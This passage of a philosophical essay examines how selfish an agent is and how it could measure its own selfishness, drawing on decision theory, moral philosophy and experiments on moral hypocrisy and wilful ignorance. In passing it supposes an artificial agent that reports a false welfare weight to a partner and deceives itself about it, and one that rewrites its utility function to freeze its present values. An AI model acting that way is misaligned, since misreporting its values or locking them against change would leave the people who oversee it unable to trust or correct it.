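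The agent with λ = 0.2 has the same problem. Before the copying, it scores giving at 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2, because it expects each copy to get 1 unit on average, and taking at 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. But after the copying, the chooser scores giving at 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and taking at 1.

The conflict arises because selfishness is an *indexical preference*, one that refers to "me", "here" or "now". The copies' preferences have the same formula, but they want different outcomes because "me" refers to a different individual in each. Before the copying, the egoist can't want each copy to care only about itself, unless it values selfishness as such. Whichever outcome it prefers, it will want both copies to prefer that outcome too. Two copies of an updateless agent would agree on how much each of them matters, whereas two copies of a typical selfish person would each care more about themselves.

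One reader objected that an agent doesn't need a detailed description of itself, since it can point to itself. A file address, for example, refers to whatever is stored there on the same computer. Moving the computer doesn't change what the address refers to, but copying the address to a computer with different files does. This could explain how people can be selfish without a description of themselves in their brains. But it brings back the copying problem, because each copy's pointer refers to that copy.

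The egoist has found a fault in its selfishness by its own standard, but fixing it needn't make the egoist much kinder. The chooser will give if it values the other copy's welfare more than half as much as its own, and it can still ignore the welfare of strangers. If the egoist could bind its copies to an agreement beforehand, it wouldn't need to change its values even that much.

### Freezing or rewinding

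Suppose the narrowing agent in room 3 notices that its values keep changing and wants them to stop. It also has to choose between A and B. Of the 20 units that B gives to others, 5 go to the other agents on red floors and 15 to the agents on blue floors.

| Values the agent could settle on | Who counts | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those it had before any observation | All eight agents | 10 | 24 | B |
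| Those it had after seeing the red floor | The four on red floors | 10 | 9 | A |
| Those it has now | Only itself | 10 | 4 | A |

Dai says that an agent like this would freeze its values. It would modify itself to have a fixed utility function that describes the individual in room 3, because that would best serve its present values. If it went back to its original values, it would choose B, which it now scores at 4.

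A person in the same position might instead think that the narrowing was the mistake, since learning the colour of a floor doesn't seem like a reason to stop caring about four people. They would then want to rewind, and if they rewound to before their first observation, they would no longer be selfish.

Dai observes that in current theories an artificial agent uses its way of deciding to judge that same way of deciding. People judge theirs by something he calls "normativity" or "philosophy", which he admits he finds mysterious. The agent would need it to decide whether its present values or its original ones should have the final say. It can't settle this by consulting either set of values, because the present ones favour freezing and the original ones favour rewinding. Dai also suggests that we might keep an "irrational" way of deciding, perhaps because we value not becoming too alien. He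 doesn't choose between freezing, rewinding and this third option.

The case for rewinding depends on the agent having started out unselfish. The narrowing agent did, but only because Dai designed it that way. An agent like AIXI has pursued its own reward from the beginning. If it went back to the probabilities it had before the coin toss, it would pay Omega, but still to increase its own expected reward. People might be more like AIXI, since there is little reason to think newborn babies care about everyone equally.

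Experience sometimes narrows what we care about, and this is not always a mistake. Parents come to love their own child more than other children after meeting that child, and few would want to undo this.

Another reader suggested describing the narrowing agent as having had one selfish goal all along and gradually finding out whom the goal was about. On that description, the red floor changed the agent's beliefs, not its values, so it has no earlier values to go back to. Both descriptions are equally accurate about what the agent saw and did. Whether it has an unselfish past to return to depends on which one it accepts.

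### Which individuals count as oneself?

To freeze its selfish values, an agent must specify exactly whom those values cover. Armstrong (2011) developed a decision theory for agents who don't know which of several people they are, and found that what they should do can depend on whether they are selfish. He later concluded that "selfish" doesn't describe a single set of values.

His example begins with a coin toss. A machine creates one person if the coin lands heads, and two people in separate rooms if it lands tails. Each person can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. How much should a selfish person pay for it?

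Call the two people in the tails world Jack and Roger. Jack might reason that on heads there was an even chance that the machine would create Roger instead of him, and that he doesn't care what happens in a world without him. If the price is £x, he expects to gain

0.5(1 − x) + 0.25(−x) + 0.25(0) = 0.5 − 0.75x

so he should buy at any price below about 67p. But Jack and Roger are exactly alike. Jack might therefore care about whoever exists in the heads world, just as we would probably treat a perfect copy of a friend as the friend. He then expects to gain

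0.5(1 − x) + 0.5(−x) = 0.5 − x

and should buy only below 50p. At a price of 60p, the first Jack expects to gain 5p and the second expects to lose 10p.

*Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* considers such cases from the perspective of a gnome waiting in one of the rooms before the toss. The gnome could be in either room, and the coin could land either way, so there are four equally likely situations. In three of them, a person will appear in its room, and in two of those three the coupon will pay. A gnome that cared only about that person would therefore agree with the first Jack.

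Armstrong thinks it is pointless to ask which Jack is really selfish. In a world without copies, both would behave as selfish people normally do, and our idea of selfishness comes from that world. We can extend the idea to stranger worlds in more than one way, and each extension is a different utility function. For example, someone who values whoever inherits their memories would happily use a teleporter that destroys the original and builds a copy elsewhere, but someone who values only their present body would not.

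Some of these extensions are unstable. An agent that considers only an act's effects and values its own future, but not its fellow copies, will want to change before someone copies it. Yet one of the most extreme versions is stable. An agent that regards each of its future selves as a stranger it doesn't value would soon die, but it wouldn't count its death as a loss.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* describes a related argument by Parfit. Suppose surgeons transplant half of your brain into one body and half into another, and both people wake up with your memories, traits and goals. You would have reason to care specially about both, but they can't both be you, because they are different people. Parfit concludes that special concern depends on psychological connections such as memory, not on identity. If so, you may have less reason than you thought to care about a distant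 future self who has few such connections to you.

Some egoists reply that an unbroken chain of connections is enough to justify special concern for a future self. You remember last year, and last year you remembered the year before, so the chain connects you to your childhood even if you have forgotten it. But young people sometimes dread turning into someone they wouldn't like, and see no reason for special concern about that person. Intuitions about whom to care for differ, so they don't tell the agent where to draw the boundary of "its own welfare". An agent whose code fixes this boundary could also accept everything Parfit says about identity and have no reason to move it.

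### Good for whom?

A common complaint about *rational egoism*, another name for the self-interest theory, is that it is arbitrary. If I claimed that everyone ought to help only blue-eyed people, you would ask what is special about blue eyes. The egoist seems to need a similar explanation for favouring one particular person.

The egoist might answer that we don't ask people to justify every preference. Someone who likes anchovies has reason enough to buy them. But simply liking blue-eyed people doesn't seem to justify favouring them, so the egoist has to show that self-interest is more like a taste for anchovies.

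Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that whether one can reason an egoist out of egoism depends on what the egoist claims. If he says that his happiness is good from every point of view, or what Sidgwick called the point of view of the universe, he must admit that someone else's equal happiness is just as good. From that point of view, he is only one person among many. This should lead him to value everyone's happiness equally. But if he says only that he ought to pursue his own happiness, Sidgwick saw no way to argue him out of it.

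The agent with λ = 0.2 faces the same choice. Suppose Alice and Bob both have this weight, and each claims that their own weighting is correct from every point of view. Alice's welfare would then matter five times as much as Bob's, and Bob's five times as much as Alice's, which is impossible. But if each says only "this is how I weigh things", they don't contradict each other.

G. E. Moore tried to show that the more modest claim makes no sense. He thought "my own good" could only mean that my having something is good, and if that is good, everyone has reason to promote it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies. C. D. Broad pointed out that egoists don't accept that everyone ought to pursue whatever is good. J. L. Mackie treated "good for me" as a separate idea, not as "good" plus a fact about who has it.

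Sidgwick himself defended the egoist's refusal to take the wider view, writing that "the distinction between any one individual and any other is real and fundamental". But a utilitarian can agree that each of us has our own memories and experiences and still think that everyone's welfare matters equally. The distinction allows the egoist to care more about himself, but it doesn't show that he should.

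Thomas Nagel argued against the modest form of egoism in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) by comparing concern for others with concern for one's own future. If you will need to speak Italian next year, you have a reason to study it now, even if you don't feel like it. You could deny this only by treating the present as the only real time. Nagel thought that people who see no reason to help others make a similar mistake by failing to recognise in practice that they are only one person among others who are equally real.

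He supported this by asking how you would like it if someone treated you as you treat them. If someone stands on your foot and won't move, you probably resent it as well as dislike it. Resentment implies that your pain gave the other person a reason to move. But if your pain can be a reason for him, his pain can be a reason for you.

A reader of Dai's post similarly suggested that people might act on an unspoken false assumption that other people's experiences aren't real in the way their own are. If so, selfishness would rest on a mistaken belief, and even Hume would allow that reason could correct it. But the reader suspected that deciding whether someone is a true egoist or an altruist with this false belief would itself involve a moral judgement.

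Nagel's argument probably persuades most people, because most people feel resentment and think others have reason not to hurt them. But the agent with λ = 0.2 could believe that everyone's pain is as real as its own and still give other people's pain only a fifth of the weight. If someone stood on its foot, it would want him to move, but it wouldn't have to think he had a reason to. Similarly, a chess player can see that a move would be wise for her opponent and hope he doesn't make it. The agent is then left with the modest claim that Sidgwick thought no argument could refute.

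Nagel later narrowed his position. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he allowed that a person's wish to climb Kilimanjaro might give a reason only to that person. He still held that pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it, because how it feels makes it bad, no matter who feels it. Anyone who accepts this about their own pain has a reason to relieve other people's. An agent that objects to pain only because the pain is its own does not accept this premise.

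### Caring a little and wishing to care more

In one online discussion, a participant claimed that people who care even a little about others can sensibly wish to be less selfish. His example was someone who could save a drowning child at no risk but is afraid of water. She would want to lose the fear because it stops her from doing something she cares about much more. Another participant replied that either you are that selfish or you aren't, and that it sounded like a painful strategy to act against your real values for the sake of values you would prefer to have.

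Suppose the agent with λ = 0.2 is standing by the pool. Saving the child would bring the child 100 units of welfare, but the fear would reduce the agent's own welfare by 25. The agent scores the rescue at 0.2 × 100 − 25 = −5, so it stays where it is. If a pill could remove the fear, the rescue would score 20, and the agent would gladly take the pill. A pill that raised λ to 1 and left the fear alone would make the agent jump in, which it now scores at −5. It would refuse that pill, because it sensibly wants to be less afraid but not less selfish.

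The participant who made the claim also thought it close to a tautology that it is better for people to have preferences that lead them to do better things. This is true for any way of ranking acts, including the selfish agent's, but by that agent's ranking, its existing preferences are the ones that lead to the best acts. The participant explained that when he said people "should" be more altruistic, he was judging them by a broadly utilitarian morality, whether or not they accepted it.

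For the claim to hold, the agent's selfishness would have to resemble the fear of water. Suppose the agent really gives others' welfare a weight of 0.5, but a habit of looking after itself first makes it act as if the weight were 0.2. By its real values it should choose B, but the habit leads it to choose A, so it has good reason to want to lose the habit.

People often have this kind of conflict, and their past behaviour doesn't show which side represents their values. As the first participant put it, having eaten seventeen pancakes is no argument for a dieter to eat a muffin. A person who has made many choices at a weight of 0.2 might still mean it when they say they care more than that. But if an agent's choices, plans and code all contain the same 0.2, it has no greater concern for others that its selfishness could be obstructing.

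## How could an agent measure its degree of selfishness?

So far we have assumed that the agent's welfare weight is 0.2, but an agent might not know its own weight and would then have to measure it. The measurement wouldn't show whether the weight is too low. A thermometer can show that a room is at 15°C, but whether this is too cold depends on what the room is for. Likewise, the agent needs a scale to measure how selfish it is and a target to judge whether it is too selfish.

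### Does the agent's utility depend on others' welfare?

The simplest test is to hold the agent's own welfare fixed, suppose that others are better or worse off, and see whether the agent's utility changes. A reader of *Where do selfish values come from?* defined pure selfishness in nearly this way, saying that a purely selfish agent's expected utility doesn't change if its actions stay the same and only other people's utilities change.

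The agent's own welfare has to stay fixed because selfish agents often have reasons to help others. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2009) says that a perfectly selfish person's utility function puts no direct weight on other people's utility, but that such a person might still make great sacrifices for people who are useful to him. Suppose a selfish agent pays for its neighbour's flu vaccine to avoid catching flu itself. If it were certain to stay well, the neighbour's illness would make no difference to its utility.

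The test must also vary how others are really doing, not just what the agent believes about them. Another reader objected that people can't put someone else's actual utility into their own utility function, only an estimate of it. The first reader replied that he could care about the number of ducks in a pond near his childhood home, even though he can't see it. If he cared only about his impression of the ducks, he could take a drug that made him think there were plenty.

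Sympathy makes it harder to say what "own welfare" includes. Suppose each unit others gain makes the agent 0.1 units happier, and the agent also values that gain at 0.1 for their sake. When others gain a unit, the agent's utility rises by 0.2 if we hold fixed only its narrower interests, such as health and comfort, but by 0.1 if we also hold its happiness fixed. Sen regarded acting on sympathy as egoistic in a way, because sympathetic people are satisfying their own preferences. Schmidtz (2008), in *Reasons for Altruism*, disagrees, arguing that whether a preference is egoistic depends on what it is for, not whose it is. On his view, 0.2 is the better measure.

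Schmidtz also distinguishes *concern* for others, which means caring how their lives go, from *respect*, which means accepting limits on what one may do to them. In his examples, Joe would never violate anyone's rights but doesn't care how they fare, while Jane wants to feed the poor and would happily take other people's money to do it. The counterfactual test detects Jane's concern but not Joe's respect, so Joe would count as purely selfish, although by Schmidtz's definition he isn't.

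### From a yes or no to a number

If the agent's utility does depend on others' welfare, λ measures how strongly:

λ = (change in utility per extra unit of others' welfare) ÷ (change in utility per extra unit of own welfare)

Suppose our agent has 4 units of welfare and others have 20, so its utility is 8. If others had 30, its utility would be 10, an increase of 0.2 per extra unit. An extra unit of its own welfare would add 1, so λ is 0.2 divided by 1, or 0.2. Multiplying the agent's whole utility function by 100 would multiply both increases by 100, so λ would still be 0.2.

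The economist Edgeworth (1881) used the same measure in *Mathematical Psychics*. He thought Sidgwick's division between egoists and utilitarians left out everyone in between, for whom the happiness of others "counts for a fraction". In a footnote about bargaining, he supposed that each party maximises its own utility plus λ times the other's, and called λ a coefficient of effective sympathy. He added that this describes people in their calmer moments. An agent might therefore get different results at different times.

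Edgeworth argued in the footnote that sympathy leaves people less to bargain over. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing £100, and each gets utility equal to the square root of their share. If both have λ = 0, each wants the whole £100. At λ = 0.5, each wants £80, and at λ = 1, they agree on £50 each, which maximizes total utility.

### The slider measure

Psychologists have a similar measure called *social value orientation*, which Ackermann, Fleiss and Murphy (2013) define by the weights people attach to their own outcomes and to other people's. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced a way to measure it with six choices. In each choice, the participant marks the point they like best on a line of possible payments to themselves and to another person. The table gives the payments at the two ends of each line, with the participant's own payment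 first, and what our agent would choose if each unit of payment were worth one unit of welfare to whoever received it.

| Choice | One end (self, other) | Other end (self, other) | Chosen at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | 85, 85 |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | 85, 15 |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 100, 50 |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 100, 50 |

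The score is an angle:

angle = arctan[ (average to other − 50) ÷ (average to self − 50) ]

Our agent gives itself an average of 92.5 and the other person an average of 55.8. Its angle is therefore arctan(5.8 ÷ 42.5), or about 7.8°.

Murphy and colleagues call people with angles above 57.15° altruistic, those between 22.45° and 57.15° prosocial, those between −12.04° and 22.45° individualistic, and those below −12.04° competitive. So our agent is individualistic. Each boundary is halfway between the angles that perfectly consistent people of neighbouring types would get. For example, someone who cares only about their own payment gets an angle of at most 7.82°, and someone who maximises the total paid to both people gets at least 37.09°, so the boundary between them is about 22.45°. This is a convenient place to divide the types, but it doesn't mean that someone at 22° is too selfish.

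An agent with a fixed weight λ can get only a few different scores on the slider measure. Any λ above 0 and below about 0.41 leads to the same six choices and the same angle, 7.8°. At both λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, the angle is 37.1°. So if our agent raised λ from 0.2 to 0.4, its score would stay the same. The measure is better suited to people, who often mark a point between the ends of a line. An agent with a fixed weight would do that only if it were indifferent between the ends.

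When 46 people took the test twice, a week apart, 89% stayed in the same category. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* describes an independent study that retested students after a longer interval and also found the slider measure the most reliable of the three it compared. But it found that random answers don't fall evenly into the categories. Someone who marked the middle of every line without reading it would score 22.6°, just enough to count as prosocial.

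Stable scores may not predict behaviour well. Murphy and colleagues also had 100 people take the test and then play a single prisoner's dilemma. People with higher angles cooperated more, but the correlation was only 0.24.

People with different motives can also get the same angle. Someone who always makes the two payments as equal as possible scores 37.48°, while someone who maximises the total can score anywhere from 37.09° to 52.91°. Murphy and colleagues added nine choices to tell these two motives apart. Of the 79 people whose answers were consistently prosocial, 54% were closer to equalising payments and 45% to maximising the total. Our formula for U can describe only the maximisers, because it adds up welfare regardless of how equally people share it.

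### What if everyone did the same?

An agent can depart from selfishness without giving any weight to others' welfare. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, describe one whose utility in a game with one other player is

(1 − κ) × what it gets + κ × what it would get if the other player acted as it does

They call κ the agent's *degree of morality*. The agent is selfish at κ = 0, and at κ = 1 it does whatever would be best if everyone did it. They compare the latter to Kant's rule of acting only on principles one could will as universal laws.

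In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, an agent facing a cooperator got 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, and each agent got 1 if both defected. Homo moralis scores cooperating at 3 and defecting at 5(1 − κ) + κ = 5 − 4κ, so it cooperates if κ is at least 1/2. Its behavior looks much like that of an agent with a high λ. But the formula has no term for what the other player gets, so by the counterfactual test homo moralis is purely selfish at every value of κ.

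Alger and Weibull give an example in which the two kinds of concern lead to different acts. We can picture it as two people meeting at a narrow door. If one goes first and the other waits, the one who goes first gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they both go or both wait, neither gets anything. Suppose that in one country everybody always goes first. A selfish visitor will wait, because 1 is better than 0, and the local person gets 2. An altruistic visitor with λ = 1 will wait too. But a visitor with κ = 1 thinks about what would happen if both did the same, and so tosses a coin. The local person then gets 1 on average, and would have been better off meeting the selfish visitor.

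They also prove that when individuals can't see each other's preferences, evolution favours a value of κ that depends on how often individuals interact with their own type. This value is 0 if they meet at random and 1/2 between siblings. An agent could calculate the value for its own surroundings and compare it with its own κ. But the value only predicts which preferences will spread, so an agent with a lower κ needn't regard that as a fault.

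An agent that wants to measure its selfishness therefore has to decide whether it means a low λ, a low κ or a lack of respect in Schmidtz's sense, since it could improve on one without improving on the others.

### The problem of units

Even if the agent settles on λ, the value of λ depends on the units. If we measure others' welfare in a unit five times as large, every figure for their welfare is multiplied by 0.2, and we need a different λ to describe the same agent.

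| Figures for others' welfare | Others' welfare under B | λ that fits the agent's choices | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 20 | 0.2 | 10 | 8 |
| Multiplied by 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Multiplied by 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

In the second row, the agent is perfectly impartial, and in the third it cares twice as much about others as about itself. But its choices are the same in all three rows, so they can't show which row is right. To say that 0.2 is its real weight, we need to know that a unit of others' welfare is the same size as a unit of its own.

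The sign of λ doesn't depend on the units. No change of scale can turn 0.2 into 0 or make it negative, so the agent's choices show that it cares about others at least somewhat. If it keeps the same units and its weight goes from 0.2 to 0.4, it can say that it has become less selfish. But it can't tell from either of these facts how far it is from impartiality.

The slider measure avoids the problem by counting payments, but people can get different amounts of welfare from the same payment. Suppose Bob is poor and gets five times as much welfare from each pound as the agent does. If the agent cares as much about Bob's pounds as its own, the slider measure will classify it as prosocial. But the agent is treating five units of Bob's welfare as equal to one unit of its own, so its weight on his welfare is only 0.2.

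### Comparing welfare between people

Edgeworth proposed measuring pleasure in units of the smallest increase a person can notice, and counting all such increases as equal, whoever feels them. He imagined a machine that would continuously record how intense someone's pleasure was, so that the area under the curve gave their total happiness. But even with perfect records for Alice and Bob, we would still need a rule for comparing the heights of their curves. Edgeworth admitted that nobody could prove his rule. He compared it to the principle in probability theory that we should treat cases as equally likely if we can see no relevant difference between them.

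An agent could count as impartial under Edgeworth's rule, which gives every noticeable step of pleasure equal weight, even if it gave its own welfare five times as much weight as others'. This would happen if a unit of its own welfare contained five steps and a unit of others' welfare contained only one. An agent that can rewrite itself might also divide its own pleasures into finer steps, and so appear less selfish without treating anyone better. Edgeworth accepted that, on his view, those with more capacity for pleasure should get more of the means to it.

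Another proposal relies on similarity. Edgeworth cites the psychologist Alexander Bain's advice to treat the same outward signs as evidence of the same feelings, while allowing for some people being more demonstrative. The economist John Harsanyi later argued that people get different amounts of satisfaction from things because their biology and experience differ, so if we knew enough psychology, we could work out how satisfied we would be with another person's body, history and tastes. This assumes that two people who are alike in all these ways feel the same. Harsanyi accepted that nobody could observe whether they do. The assumption is reasonable for two humans, but harder to apply to a human and a program with no body or upbringing.

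A third method doesn't rely on feelings. It scales each individual's welfare from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. Suppose A and B are the only options and Bob is the only other person affected. The agent's welfare ranges over 6 units and Bob's over 20. The agent values going from worst to best at 6 for itself and 0.2 × 20 = 4 for Bob, so the weight it gives Bob is 4/6, or about 0.67. But if we add an option that would give Bob 60 units and the agent 4, that weight becomes 12/6 = 2, even though the agent hasn't become any kinder. This method therefore seems a poor measure of selfishness unless there is a good reason to fix the set of outcomes.

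Sceptics think no method could work. The economist William Stanley Jevons, whose work Edgeworth built on, denied that anyone could mathematically compare the pleasures of different people. In 1938, Lionel Robbins retold a story about an official in India who explained to a Brahmin that everyone's happiness should count equally. The Brahmin replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with this claim but saw no way to disprove it. By the Brahmin's scale, a Brahmin who seems to weigh an untouchable's happiness a tenth as much as his own is being fair.

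The sceptics are right that choices alone can't settle the matter, but rough comparisons may be enough. Sen argued that we can be confident Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost, even without an exact exchange rate. Suppose the agent thinks that what we have called one unit of others' welfare might be worth anything from half a unit to two units of its own. Its true λ is then between 0.1 and 0.4. The agent can therefore tell that it falls short of impartiality, though not exactly how selfish it is.

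### Three standards to judge by

The agent still needs a reason to regard impartiality, or anything else, as the target. Adam Smith offered one in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He describes a European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed up China. The man is sorry but sleeps soundly, whereas he wouldn't sleep at all if he were going to lose his little finger the next day. Yet he would be horrified at the thought of sacrificing all those people to save the finger. Smith thought this was because we learn to see ourselves as an *impartial spectator* would, as only one of a multitude. He didn't think kindness was strong enough to explain it.

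This spectator might accept a λ below 1. Smith thought it right for people to look after themselves first, since they are best placed to do so. In the race for wealth, he said, a person may run as hard as they can but may not push a rival over. If option A leaves others as they were, the spectator might let the agent take it. But our agent would also take 10 units for itself if others lost 20 as a result, because 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6. That looks like pushing a rival over, so the spectator would object. The agent would need a rule against harming others as well as, or instead of, a higher λ. Applying this standard requires judging how much self-preference an impartial onlooker would accept, and Smith gives no formula for that.

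Harsanyi's standard is more exact. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he distinguishes a person's *subjective preferences*, which they actually have, from their *ethical preferences*, which they have only when they make themselves think impartially. To find their ethical preferences, the person imagines having an equal chance of being anyone in society, with that individual's tastes and circumstances.

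If our agent has an equal chance of being itself or Bob, A gives it an average of (10 + 0) / 2 = 5 units and B gives it (4 + 20) / 2 = 12. The agent therefore prefers B ethically, though it prefers A subjectively. In general, the equal chance makes it weigh everyone's welfare equally, so the target is λ = 1 and the agent's λ is 0.8 below it.

The agent will reach this result however selfish it is, because it has an equal chance of turning out to be itself or Bob, and so has as much reason to look after Bob as itself. The impartiality therefore comes from the equal chance, not from any concern the agent already had. But the agent actually knows that it isn't Bob, and it needs a moral reason to ignore this.

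Rawls agreed that people should choose principles without knowing who they will be, but he thought they should make the worst-off position as good as possible. Suppose another option gave the agent and Bob 9 units each. Harsanyi would still prefer B, with its average of 12, while Rawls's rule would favour the equal split, because the agent gets only 4 under B. Choosing between these rules is a further value judgement.

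The result of Harsanyi's test also depends on the choice of units. If we multiply Bob's figures by 0.2, A has an average of 5 and B an average of (4 + 4) / 2 = 4, so an impartial agent would choose A. On that scale, our agent already has λ = 1 and meets the target. It can't conclude from Harsanyi's test that it is too selfish until it has decided how Bob's welfare compares with its own.

Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) allows for more kinds of motive. In his example, two boys have a large apple and a small one. The first boy politely lets the other choose and is annoyed when he takes the large apple. The other boy asks which one he would have taken, and the first boy says the small one. "Then what are you complaining about?" asks the other, since that is the one he got. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he should be pleased that his friend has the large one.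 His annoyance suggests that he would have been following a rule of good manners, a motive that a single ranking of apples doesn't reveal.

Sen proposed that a person should rank outcomes and also rank the possible rankings of outcomes. He called the second kind of ranking a *meta-ranking*. Our agent could put the ranking with λ = 1 first, λ = 0.2 second and λ = 0 last. It would then regard itself as too selfish, but better than it might have been. It could also include rankings that no value of λ describes, such as one that puts keeping promises before anyone's welfare. It wouldn't need to measure how far apart the rankings are.

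But a meta-ranking doesn't have to favour morality. Sen said that a meta-ranking could equally express a political ideology or the interests of a class. The method also allows an agent to put the ranking with λ = 0 first, and that agent would conclude that its weight of 0.2 was too generous.

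## Can an agent trust its own account of how selfish it is?

Suppose an agent thinks its welfare weight should be 0.5 and believes it already is. If the weight is really 0.2, the agent falls short of its own standard without knowing it. The agent may struggle to discover this, because the values it is trying to measure can influence what it notices and reports.

A selfish agent usually benefits from knowing its own λ, since accurate information helps it plan, but not always from reporting it honestly. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the agent could gain by faking a high λ, so it might correctly measure its λ as 0.2 and report 0.8. If its partner could read its beliefs but not its λ, the agent would have a reason to deceive itself about λ too.

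### Reading the code or watching the choices

An agent that stores λ in a file can read the value there, but it still has to check that the number controls what it does. If the stored value is 0.5, the agent should score option A at 10 and option B at 14, and choose B. If it chooses A, another part of the program may be overriding the file, or the agent may be wrong about how much others would gain.

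A trained neural network has no such file. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers looked for something similar by having a language model divide resources with another player. The prompts were identical except that they cast the model as either generous or selfish. It gave away 49.1% on average in the generous role and 22.1% in the selfish one. The researchers then identified the 2,048 internal features most strongly associated with this difference, about 0.024% of those they could examine. But they needed examples of generous and selfish behaviour to find these features. It also isn't clear which of the two roles, if either, shows the model's own values.

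Other agents, including people, have to infer their values partly from their behaviour. If our agent remembers taking A over B, it can conclude that its λ is below 0.3, but only if it believed that B would give others 20 units. If it had believed they would gain only 10, it would have taken A even with λ = 0.5, because B would have scored 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. An agent that underestimates what others need whenever helping them would require a large sacrifice could therefore make many selfish choices and still think of itself as generous.

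There is some evidence that people's beliefs change in this way. *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors* (Ahumada, Chen and colleagues, 2022) repeated an experiment by Di Tella and colleagues in which people could take tokens from a partner. The partner might have accepted a side payment that made everyone's tokens worth less. Some people could take up to eight tokens and others only two, but the partners didn't know which, so the limit couldn't have affected their behaviour. Even so, the people who could take eight were 22.5 percentage points more likely to believe that their partner had accepted the payment. The original experiment found a difference of 32.5 points, and the smaller difference in the replication narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The original also found that people who could take eight tokens had a lower opinion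 of partners in general, but the replication did not.

### Forecasts of one's own generosity

Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, asked whether people who expect to be more generous than their peers are wrong about themselves or about others. They compared people's predictions about themselves and their peers with what people did. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, reports their results for buying daffodils and playing the prisoner's dilemma. He also reports results from a later study with Emily Balcetis in which a research assistant spilled a box of jigsaw pieces.

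| Behaviour | Forecast for oneself | Forecast for others | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Help pick up the jigsaw pieces when alone | About 90% | 72% | 50% |
| Help pick them up in a group of three | About 90% | 50% | 23% |

People overestimated their own generosity every time. They also overestimated other people's, but by less, and they correctly expected others to help less in a group. Dunning attributes this to people predicting their own behaviour from their intentions and forgetting how much circumstances will affect them. An agent that did the same would measure the λ it intends to have, which may differ from the λ it acts on.

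People may not even know whether they are more generous than average. When Dunning and his colleagues asked students whether they would vote, the students' forecasts had a correlation of 0.51 with whether they voted. Forecasts by strangers who knew five facts about each student did almost as well, at 0.48.

Not everyone overestimates their own generosity. At a summer school on Mallorca, children from more individualist countries such as Britain gave away far fewer sweets than they had predicted, but children from more collectivist countries such as Spain predicted their giving fairly accurately. Dunning's laboratory has found the overestimate repeatedly, but the follow-up studies of generosity that he cites come from the same laboratory, so they aren't independent replications.

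### The coin flip

The psychologist Daniel Batson studied people who could appear fair without being fair. *In a Very Different Voice* (1997) reports experiments in which each participant assigned one task to themselves and another to someone else. One task had positive consequences for whoever did it, and the other was dull. When nobody mentioned morality, 16 of 20 people took the better task, though only one of the 20 said afterwards that this was the moral thing to do. In another study, the experimenters suggested flipping a coin. Ten of 20 people did so, and nine of those ten got the better task. With a fair coin and honest reporting, this would happen only about 1% of the time.

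Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, considered two ways in which such people might still appear moral to themselves. They could misperceive what they did as moral, or avoid comparing it with their moral standards. The experiments gave evidence that avoiding the comparison is important. This would be a problem for an agent trying to measure its own selfishness, because it could remember every choice accurately without ever asking what those choices showed about it.

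Later studies conflict on whether these people deceive themselves. A paper with the same main title, *Moral hypocrisy*, reports three studies with 256 participants. People let a supposedly fair coin decide the payoffs only if they could fudge the result, which suggests that they knew what they were doing. But Live Science's *Why We're All Moral Hypocrites* describes a similar experiment in which 85% of 42 people took the easier task instead of letting a computer assign tasks at random, and thought their decision was fair. Sie (2015) argues that people who act like Batson's participants may care about morality so much that they deceive themselves about their motives, rather than caring only about appearances. On that view, a selfish act with a moral excuse isn't good evidence that someone's λ is zero.

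### Choosing not to know

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2006), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang gave people another way to avoid seeing themselves as selfish. A "dictator" chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. Most dictators who knew these payments chose the equal split. In another version, dictators knew their own payment from each option, but not which option gave the stranger $5 and which gave $1. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% didn't.

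The original comparison used only 35 dictators, but two replications found similar results.

| Experiment | Took the $6 when they knew it left the other with $1 | Took the $6 in the same situation when they could avoid knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Dana, Weber and Kuang | 26% | 63% |
| Larson and Capra | 22% | 78% |
| Ahumada and colleagues | 17% | 55% |

Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, recruited 54 students and ran the experiment so that even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. Their dictators opened one of two folders, so looking took no more effort than not looking, and 53% still chose not to look. Ahumada and colleagues used data from 213 people and made the recipient a children's hospital instead of a stranger.

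A fixed weight λ on the stranger's welfare can't easily explain these results. If we count each dollar as one unit of welfare, a dictator who knows that taking the $6 will leave the stranger with $1 scores that option at 6 + λ and the equal split at 5 + 5λ, so the equal split is better if λ is above 1/4. A dictator who doesn't look expects the stranger to get $3 on average from either option, so the options score 6 + 3λ and 5 + 3λ, and the $6 is better at every λ. An agent that takes the $6 without looking therefore learns nothing about its λ from that choice.

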